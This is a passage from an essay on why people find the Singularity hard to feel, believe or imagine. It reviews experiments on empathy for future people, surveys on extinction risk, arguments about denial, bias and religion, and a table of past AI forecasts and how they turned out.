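Coleman and DeSteno tested this in four experiments with 4,698 people (*Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, 2024). In the first, 399 participants read about a woman named Mary who trips while jogging and breaks her ankle in either 2022 or 2047. Those who read the 2047 version felt about a quarter of a standard deviation less distress, but the two groups showed no statistically significant difference in how much pain they thought she felt. The second experiment, in which 672 people read about Mary having trouble breathing, gave much the same result.

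In the third study, 2,448 people could give up to $20 to a charity that reduces air pollution. Half of them read that it would help people alive today, and half that it would help people 200 years from now. On a nine-point scale, average empathy was 6.03 for someone with a respiratory illness in the present and 5.33 for someone with one in the future. Donations averaged $10.50 to help people today and $9.89 to help people in the future.

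In the fourth experiment, some of the 1,179 participants spent 30 seconds imagining Mary 200 years from now, including the expression on her face and the sounds she made. Their empathy rose to about the level of people who had read about a present-day Mary. But nobody did the exercise for present-day Mary, and it might increase empathy for anyone. If so, doing it for both Marys would leave the gap in empathy as wide as before.

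Participants in these experiments read that the suffering would happen, so doubts about whether it would are less likely to explain the result. The effects are small, though, and a difference of 61 cents is much less extreme than the blank that Carlsmith describes. Mary also has ordinary complaints that most people can imagine. Coleman and DeSteno suggest that the harms and benefits of technology that doesn't exist yet may be harder to imagine because people have less experience to draw on.

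If the Singularity felt unreal mainly because it seemed far away, people should worry more as AI improves. Carlsmith did, but he has also noticed that worry can fade as AI improves. Someone who watches a machine pass a two-hour coding interview in four minutes, while sitting in the same flat with the same back pain, may decide that this can't be the frightening thing they had in mind. As events get closer, they can start to seem ordinary before people have had time to fear them.

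### Keeping the belief apart from daily life

People can sincerely hold a belief in one setting and ignore it in others. Carlsmith writes that he still keeps the word "singularity" in a part of his mind for "a certain kind of conversation", separate from ordinary things like the dirty car outside his window. Such a person might predict superintelligence within ten years on a forum and then take out a thirty-year mortgage without seeing any connection. If this is common, the probabilities people give and the choices they make should have little effect on each other.

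The best evidence concerns human extinction from any cause. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans and 143 Chinese people how likely extinction was this century. The median answer was 5 per cent among the Americans and 15 per cent among the Chinese. Nearly two thirds of the Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's "very highest priority". But when another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind law and order and ahead of transport and car crashes.

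Most participants also said that extinction would have to be more likely before it deserved top priority. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, the researchers tried to lower that threshold by first asking half of them about a risk to everyone in a city of one million people. The median threshold fell from 20 to 9.5 per cent. Participants then rated their preference between spending on extinction risks and on five current problems, on a scale from −3 to +3. The average was 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A short course in weighing probabilities against stakes didn't change people's priorities either.

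We would expect this if people kept their beliefs about extinction apart from their decisions, but there are other explanations. Someone may put healthcare first because they care more about people who are ill now, which is a moral view rather than a failure to connect beliefs with decisions. The answers also depended heavily on how the researchers asked. Extinction did badly in the ranking, but in direct comparisons it did slightly better, on average, than the current problems.

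Believing something without feeling it can be harmless, as the case of the student who wrote the note of caution shows. The student had acted on their beliefs about AI for some time without feeling them, and became less able to act once they began to feel them.

### Denial

*Denying the Singularity*, published on the website Transpolitica, argues that the Singularity should be taken seriously and that many critics reject the idea because it frightens them. It draws on the anthropologist Ernest Becker, who argued in *The Denial of Death* that people create religions, philosophies and art partly to numb their dread of dying. On this view, critics grasp at any comforting argument, such as that AI is overhyped, that humanity has survived several earlier singularities, or that someone can always pull the plug.

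If people were in denial, they would believe a claim less when its consequences were worse, even if the evidence were the same. Meikle found this pattern in experiments, but the effect was small, so fear may account for some disbelief, though probably not most of it. The extinction survey is evidence against deep denial, because respondents put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, close to the median of 6 per cent in a recent survey of experts.

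It is also too easy to accuse someone of denial. *Elisabeth Kübler-Ross' Five Stages of the Singularity* (Danaylov, 2011) applies the five stages of grief (denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance) to reactions to the Singularity. It puts anyone who says "the singularity is not going to happen" in the first stage, which leaves no place for someone who has looked at the evidence and disagrees. In debates about AI risk, each side can explain the other's psychology without answering its arguments. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of such debates, found six speakers who blamed complacency or denial for the neglect of safety. Two others thought that fiction and culture had taught people to be afraid, and one blamed male anxiety about status.

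*Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* reports interviews with 20 health care workers, 13 of whom discussed AI as strange or unnerving. A family doctor said that an AI able to do everything was possible in theory and "very, very scary", then added that it was "probably more science fiction". It is hard to tell whether he was pushing away a frightening thought or had considered it and decided it was unlikely.

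The LessWrong post *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI* illustrates its reasons with invented characters, but a commenter discussing it describes their own reaction, which was a little different from denial. They found the case for AI catastrophe convincing and had no good reply to it, but "the conclusion just sounded silly." They were more embarrassed by the idea than afraid of it, and now avoid science fiction imagery when explaining it to others.

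### Loss of a role and of plans

Some people are less afraid that the Singularity will kill them than that it will leave them with no place in the world. They may have spent years learning a profession or saving for a child's education, and the Singularity could make that effort pointless even if it went well. If fear of this loss causes their distress, the distress should be strongest in people whose identity and plans depend on work that AI might do, and it should persist even in those who expect abundance for everyone.

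The psychiatrist So Hye Jo's review *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (2026) separates this fear from fear of catastrophe. It divides AI anxiety into five kinds, including one about losing a job or role and another about human survival. Losing a job or role can threaten a person's sense of worth as well as their income. Jo reports that young adults who often use generative AI are increasingly anxious, probably because of insecure work and uncertain careers. But anxiety is also particularly high among people over 60 and retirees, who have no job to lose. Jo attributes this to unfamiliar technology and a lack of confidence in using it, so a high score on an AI anxiety scale doesn't necessarily mean that someone is mourning their plans.

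Jo doesn't regard AI anxiety as a psychiatric diagnosis and says there is little evidence that it causes mental illness. In a study of 217 Romanian adults, stress from AI-related technology accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in anxiety. The study measured both at the same time, so anxious people may simply have found the technology more stressful.

Loss explains why people feel distressed better than it explains why they feel numb. Distress and numbness may be connected, since Jo notes that people who are very anxious about keeping up with AI may avoid it and lose interest in learning. Someone who stops reading about AI out of anxiety could look as indifferent as someone who never cared.

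### Hope

Kurzweil's version of the Singularity offers an escape from disease, ageing and perhaps death. Someone who badly wants that escape may suspect that they believe in the Singularity only because they want it. Others see that longing in the idea's supporters and dismiss the idea as a religion for engineers. Transpolitica recommends using an attractive vision of the future to counter denial, but admits that winning an argument by emotional appeal is often dangerous.

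If hope makes people distrustful, adding a wonderful consequence to a forecast should make them agree with it less. The pleasant consequences Meikle tested did not have this effect, but they were much more modest than immortality, so a bigger promise might still make people suspicious.

Hope and fear may also be harder to separate than they seem. Yudkowsky argues in *Eutopia is Scary* that even a good future would frighten a visitor from the past, as the modern world would frighten Benjamin Franklin. Someone who feels uneasy about a promised paradise might be imagining it more accurately than someone who feels only delight.

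One study has directly tested the suspicion that supporters believe in the Singularity because they need it to be true. The computer scientist Pattie Maes had noticed that colleagues who hoped to upload their minds to computers tended to expect the technology just in time to save them from death. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared the dates in 95 predictions of human-level AI with the forecasters' life expectancies and found no sign of this pattern.

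## Whether difficulty in imagining the Singularity is a reason to doubt it

Because the forecasters had given dates, Armstrong and Sotala could check whether the forecasters' hopes had shaped those dates. Most arguments from psychology aren't checked in this way. Some people say they can't imagine the Singularity, so it probably won't happen. Others say the sceptics are biased, so it probably will, or that the believers are biased, so it won't.

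### From "I cannot imagine it" to "it is unlikely"

In the early 1980s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the simulation heuristic, the habit of judging events less likely when they are harder to imagine. In a 1985 experiment by Steven Sherman and colleagues, students read about a disease that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Those who imagined having familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to catch it than students who had only read the list. When the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, imagining them made students think they were less likely to catch the disease, though this difficulty doesn't affect how contagious a disease is.

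A commenter on Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *What Evidence Ease of Imagination?* called this kind of reasoning an "argument by failed search". A failed search is good evidence that something is absent if the search would probably have found it had it been there. Someone who empties a small drawer and finds no keys can be nearly sure that the keys are elsewhere, but someone who only glances around a dark warehouse has learned very little.

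Difficulty in picturing life after the Singularity is weak evidence about whether it will happen. Suppose someone gives the Singularity a 10 per cent chance. They think they would have a 95 per cent chance of finding it hard to picture if it were coming, and a 90 per cent chance if it weren't, since the idea is strange either way. Finding it hard to picture should then raise their estimate from 10 per cent to about 10.5. The difficulty therefore gives believers little support either, although some treat it as a sign that Vinge was right.

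Being unable to imagine how the Singularity could come about is a better reason for doubt. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I*, written around 2014, points out that science fiction writers tend to skip the moment when a machine becomes intelligent. In Vinge's own novella *True Names* (1981), a formidable AI grows by accident from a scrap of a cancelled security program, and Vinge explains this in a few paragraphs near the end. In *The Terminator*, the military computer Skynet "got smart". If people who think about this for a living can't describe how a machine would become intelligent, perhaps nobody knows how to make it happen.

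That worry was reasonable in 2014. It is weaker now because developers can describe in detail how they make AI systems more capable, though they don't know whether the same methods will lead to superintelligence.

A route that is easy to imagine can also mislead people. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and might get bored with chess. Deep Blue beat Kasparov but could do nothing else.

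LessWrong's *absurdity heuristic* describes a different habit, that of classing highly untypical situations as absurd or impossible. Anyone can picture a dead man sitting up at his own funeral, but they would still call a report of it absurd. Many people react to the Singularity this way, including some who have no trouble picturing it.

Yudkowsky thinks that people's sense of what is absurd has been a terrible guide to the future. In a passage that Scott Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, he argues that over the past few centuries people would have done better to say "I don't know" than "Absurd!" One of his examples is Lee de Forest, a radio pioneer whom prosecutors accused of fraud in 1913, partly for saying that people would soon be able to send the human voice across the Atlantic.

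De Forest is a hand-picked example, though. A few decades earlier, the Keely Motor Company had raised a fortune from investors for an engine that supposedly drew on a mysterious force in water, and those who called it absurd were right. Nobody has a complete list of the strange predictions people have made, but most surely failed, and failures are easier to forget.

Strangeness is therefore some evidence against a claim. Suppose that 2 per cent of strange predictions come true. Raising one of them to even odds takes evidence that is 49 times as likely if the prediction is true as if it is false. Three independent findings, each four times as likely if the prediction is true, would be more than enough, because together they multiply to 64. So strangeness is a good reason to start with a low estimate, but not to keep it low once there is evidence about the particular claim. The starting estimate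 also depends on the comparison group, since the Singularity seems less likely when grouped with predicted apocalypses than with predictions about computers.

Alexander defends the absurdity heuristic on other grounds. He had mocked Neom, a Saudi plan that included a skyscraper about as long as Ireland, without calculating anything. He could have calculated that it would cost ten times its budget, but that argument would have assumed that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than anyone else, and his only support for this was that the alternative seemed absurd. Every argument has to stop at some assumption like this. He thinks a writer can fairly stop at one the readers already accept, but not on a question where informed people disagree. The Singularity is clearly such a question.

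He advises someone thinking alone to record their forecasts and check them against what happens. If things they give a 1 per cent chance happen a third of the time, they are dismissing too much. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 may have had this problem, but nobody can tell from one miss.

Whether a prediction breaks physical law is a firmer test than whether it feels absurd. Yudkowsky notes that none of the twentieth century's surprises broke the conservation of energy, which physicists knew by 1850 (although they later had to count mass as a form of energy). A machine cleverer than any human would pass this test, although growth that really became infinite would not.

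### From "the sceptics are biased" to "it is coming"

*Not Built to Think About AI*, a chapter of Luke Muehlhauser's e-book on the intelligence explosion, lists ways in which he thinks human minds go wrong about superhuman AI. Muehlhauser was head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute when he wrote it. One of the errors he lists comes from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In a 1978 study, people thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease did, although disease killed sixteen times as many. Nobody had met a superhuman AI, so the only examples that came to mind were from fiction, where the heroes usually find a way to win.

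He also argues that people overestimate the chance that several things will all go right, and underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will go wrong. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel had found this pattern in bets on drawing marbles from a bag, with each marble put back after the draw.

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Seven reds in a row from a bag that is 90 per cent red | 48 per cent |
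| One red from a bag that is half red | 50 per cent |
| At least one red in seven draws from a bag that is 10 per cent red | 52 per cent |

Most people preferred the 48 per cent bet to the 50 per cent one, and the 50 per cent bet to the 52 per cent one, the reverse of the correct order.

Even if sceptics make all these mistakes, it doesn't follow that the Singularity is coming. Similarly, if a thermometer hanging in direct sunlight reads 30 degrees, the reading is unreliable, but that doesn't mean the air is cold.

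C. S. Lewis coined the name "Bulverism" for assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining how they came to be so silly. In a passage quoted by Futility Closet (2023), he compares finding out whether a belief is true to checking a sum. The only way to check it is to work through it, and the wishes of the person who did it are no help. A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes his point that a Bulverist attributes opponents' beliefs only to causes and his own only to reasons.

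Accusations of bias are also too easy to make. Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), another piece by Alexander, observes that everyone is biased all the time, so an opponent can always find a bias to point to. The programmer Ben Kuhn adds that anyone who thinks the other side is more biased must also think their own side has better evidence, and could present that evidence instead.

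In his chapter, Muehlhauser mainly argues that intuitions about superhuman AI probably come from films, so people should set them aside and reason explicitly. Readers might take from the chapter the weaker argument that sceptics' mistakes prove something about when superintelligence will arrive, but he never says this. He argues separately that most superintelligent machines would be dangerous, because a machine pursuing almost any goal could use the matter people are made of and would expect them to resist. Readers can assess that argument without knowing anything about psychology.

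Still, he mostly applies the biases in one direction. Films about murderous machines could also make such machines seem more likely than they are. People might also be too confident in a long argument for the Singularity, just as they are too confident about seven reds in a row.

Exponential growth bias can't settle the matter either, since studying sceptics doesn't show whether AI progress will keep compounding.

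Evidence of bias can justify giving someone's opinion less weight. If a person doubts the Singularity only because most economists do, and then learns that most economists have never looked at the evidence about AI, they have less reason to doubt it. They are back to whatever they would have thought if they hadn't known what economists think.

### From "the believers are biased" to "it is false"

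Michael Wulfsohn (2018), in *The tyranny of the god scenario*, describes how one picture of the future dominated his thinking. In this "god scenario", a superintelligent machine arrives suddenly, within a few decades, and has complete power over humanity. If asked, he would have put its probability well below 50 per cent. But the alternatives, such as a slow climb from human-level AI, felt much less real, and he hardly thought about them. Even a funny video of a dog barking at its reflection reminded him how helpless people might become. Carlsmith, who found the argument strong but felt very little, had almost the opposite experience.

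Several of the reasons Wulfsohn gives for finding the scenario compelling have nothing to do with whether it is true. He liked science fiction, his self-esteem depended on his own intelligence, and he had first read about superintelligence in a very engaging blog post. A sceptic could easily use this list against believers in general.

But his reasons for moving away from the god scenario weren't purely logical either. He had begun to study AI safety as a problem of international cooperation and thought he could contribute more if the future were less dramatic, so he wanted the other scenarios to be more likely. If such wishes are a reason to doubt his old view, the same applies to his new one. He thought the god scenario probably appealed to many people in AI safety, but said he had no basis to conclude that it had led them to make bad decisions.

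Detailed stories cause a better-documented mistake, the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked some professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland that year and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave a probability about three times as high, although relations could also have been suspended for other reasons.

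*AI 2027* could have the same effect on readers. If a story has twenty independent details, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 12 per cent. Each added detail makes the story less likely to be true, but may make it more convincing. Critics can make a related mistake if they conclude that a story's ending is unlikely because some detail is almost certainly wrong. Events might lead to the same ending in another way. A story in which the AI boom collapses, investors flee and research stalls also becomes less likely with each added detail.

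Arguments with many premises need the same care. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016) is a talk that the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave in Zagreb, subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People". He sets out six premises behind the case for an intelligence explosion:

1. Thinking minds exist.
2. The brain is an ordinary, though very complicated, arrangement of matter.
3. Many other kinds of mind are possible, including much cleverer ones.
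4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. An artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics.
6. It would want to improve itself, whatever its other goals.

Someone who gives each of the six premises a 90 per cent chance, and treats them as independent, should give all six together only a 53 per cent chance. At 80 per cent each, the figure falls to 26 per cent. But almost nobody doubts the premise that thinking minds exist, and an intelligence explosion may not need the sixth premise, since companies are already trying to improve AI whether or not it wants to improve. Counting premises is a useful check on overconfidence, but each one still has to be judged separately.

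The subtitle suggests that clever people have a weakness for the idea, but Cegłowski opens with an example of a better way to judge it. In 1945, before the first atomic bomb test, someone asked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. The physicists at Los Alamos worked out the reaction and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Their answer didn't depend on whether the person who asked was a nervous type. Cegłowski adds that they could trust it because the laws of nuclear reactions were simple and fairly well understood. Nobody has comparable laws for intelligence, which may be why people so often turn to the psychology of those debating the idea instead.

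El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, responds better to *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by examining each step of the argument they share: an intelligence explosion, superintelligence and lethal misalignment. He overstates how firmly *AI 2027* predicts disaster, since one of its two endings avoids it. He also finished writing in November 2025, before Anthropic released figures on how much of its research Claude leads.

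### Religion and money

The science fiction writer Ken MacLeod's phrase "the rapture for nerds" compares the Singularity to the moment when, in some Christian beliefs, the faithful rise to heaven. The religion scholar Robert Geraci made the comparison in detail in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), arguing that popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, in which a decisive break is near and people will then live in perfected bodies in a transformed world.

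Kurzweil replies that his predictions come from data on computing, but Fisher and Severini show why that reply doesn't satisfy his critics. Kurzweil has called the Singularity humanity's "destiny" and expects intelligence to spread from Earth until it saturates the universe. When a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." These claims sound more like a creed than a forecast, but his plot of 49 computers doesn't depend on them.

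A prediction's resemblance to a religious story is weak evidence against it. Many preachers have pointed out that nuclear war resembles Armageddon, but nuclear weapons are real. It would be a stronger reason for doubt if believers in the Singularity set a new date whenever the old one passed, as followers of a failed prophet do.

The science writer John Horgan (2025) recalls in *The Singularity Cult* that he thought the movement was a harmless joke when he debated Kurzweil at a conference in 2008. He still calls it a cult, but he now takes the idea seriously, partly because ChatGPT surprised him and partly because rich and powerful men believe in it. He also stands by his objection that science still has no cure for cancer or mental illness and can't explain how brains make minds.

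*The End Is A.I* also mixes the religious comparison with a real argument. It says that building superhuman AI requires understanding the human brain, which nobody does, so belief in the Singularity is a form of faith. Progress in AI has since weakened that premise, because developers have built far more general systems without working out how people think. Deciding whether the Singularity was a religion would not have tested the premise.

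Other critics see financial motives behind the idea rather than religious ones. James O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in *Noema* in December 2025, argues that talk of godlike machines serves the companies building them. Investors forgive the losses of a company that may be making humanity's last invention, and governments hesitate to restrain the company in case a rival succeeds first. The talk also draws attention away from warehouse workers whose movements software already controls, and from poorly paid moderators who look at violent images all day so that AI can learn to filter them.

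O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities in Cork, is persuasive about who benefits from the idea, but his history is less reliable. He credits von Neumann with the idea of machines that improve their own design, but Ulam's sentence doesn't mention such machines. The idea is also older than the companies. Good had nothing to sell in 1965, and Vinge had at most a few novels to sell in 1983.

The investor Marc Andreessen, who has a great deal of money in AI, also makes an argument from interests, but against the other side. Fisher and Severini quote him as saying that some of the people who warn about AI are executives who hope regulation will protect them from competitors. Both he and O'Sullivan could be wrong about the technology even if they are right about the motives.

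O'Sullivan also believes that the prophecy is partly self-fulfilling, because it attracts money and researchers. Fisher and Severini agree that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. But if so, the interests behind the idea make it more likely to come true. O'Sullivan writes that his proposals, which include citizens' assemblies and proof of safety before release, don't depend on whether superintelligence arrives. Read that way, his essay is an argument about who should decide, and he doesn't make the mistake.

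Altman's statement that the Singularity is here should carry less weight because he runs a company that gains from the idea, but this doesn't show that he is wrong. Similarly, a drug company's profits are a good reason to want an independent trial, not evidence that the drug fails.

Fisher and Severini make a more precise criticism of this kind, about the expert surveys that Bostrom relied on in *Superintelligence* to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Only 31 per cent of those invited to one survey answered, and about two thirds of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who made the surveys. Such a group probably contained too many believers. This is a good reason to trust the surveys less, but it doesn't show what a better survey would have found.

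They think that believers and sceptics really disagree about three things: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether innovation will keep overcoming the obstacles to it. In their view, nobody can settle these questions scientifically, and anyone certain that a transformation is coming has to be certain about all three. That is a fair description of the boldest believers. But past predictions can partly answer the third question, because people have been making predictions with dates for over sixty years.

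### What happened to the dates

Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. In 1993, Vinge expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Popular Science reports this as 2030 "at the absolute latest", which is firmer than what he wrote.

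| Forecaster | Year made | Prediction | Due | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 | Failed |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | 2000 | Didn't happen |
| Marvin Minsky | 1970 | Human-level general intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | Failed |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Not shown |
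| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1999 | Machines match human intelligence | 2029 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | The Singularity | 2045 | Open |

Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later said that the magazine had misquoted him. Good called the machine only more likely than not, so his estimate could have been right even though the machine wasn't built in time. Vinge's forecast is the hardest to judge because it was about when the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist. Nobody had built such an intelligence by 2023, but if someone builds one in 2029 with methods that existed in 2023, people could reasonably say that the means were already there.

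O'Sullivan says that human-level AI has stayed a couple of decades away since the middle of the last century. Armstrong and Sotala's collection gives him some support, since more than a third of its predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Kurzweil is an exception because he has not moved his dates. He repeated both in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), and 2029, once thirty years away, is now three years away. The real test will be whether he sets a later date if 2029 passes without human-level AI.

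Sceptics have been wrong too, as with Hofstadter's guess about chess and Modis's ceiling of 72 per cent for American Internet use, though Modis said he meant the figure loosely. Sceptics give dates less often, saying for example "not in my lifetime", so they have fewer chances to be proved wrong in public.

The forecasts for 2029 and 2045 differ in how easy they are to check. Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer will pass a Turing test by 2029. Three judges will each interview the computer and three people, spending two hours on each. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human and be ranked at least as human as two of the people. This test is much harder than the usual version. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5, playing a character, for the human 73 per cent of the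 time in five-minute conversations.

Even a win for Kurzweil wouldn't show that machines match people at everything, since a computer could pass the test by talking well. He also predicted that the artificial intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. Nobody has a unit for measuring this, so both sides could claim to have been right.

Vinge's prediction for 2030 requires a machine that is better than people at thinking, including at designing machines. Rapid technological progress alone isn't enough. Musk's and Altman's declarations therefore don't fulfil the prediction, and neither does an AI that leads a quarter of a company's research under human supervision. A system that chose its own research questions and regularly produced better research than the best human teams would come much closer. If nothing of the kind exists by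 the end of 2030, Vinge's prediction will have failed, but this won't refute Chalmers's argument, because it allows centuries for the first step.
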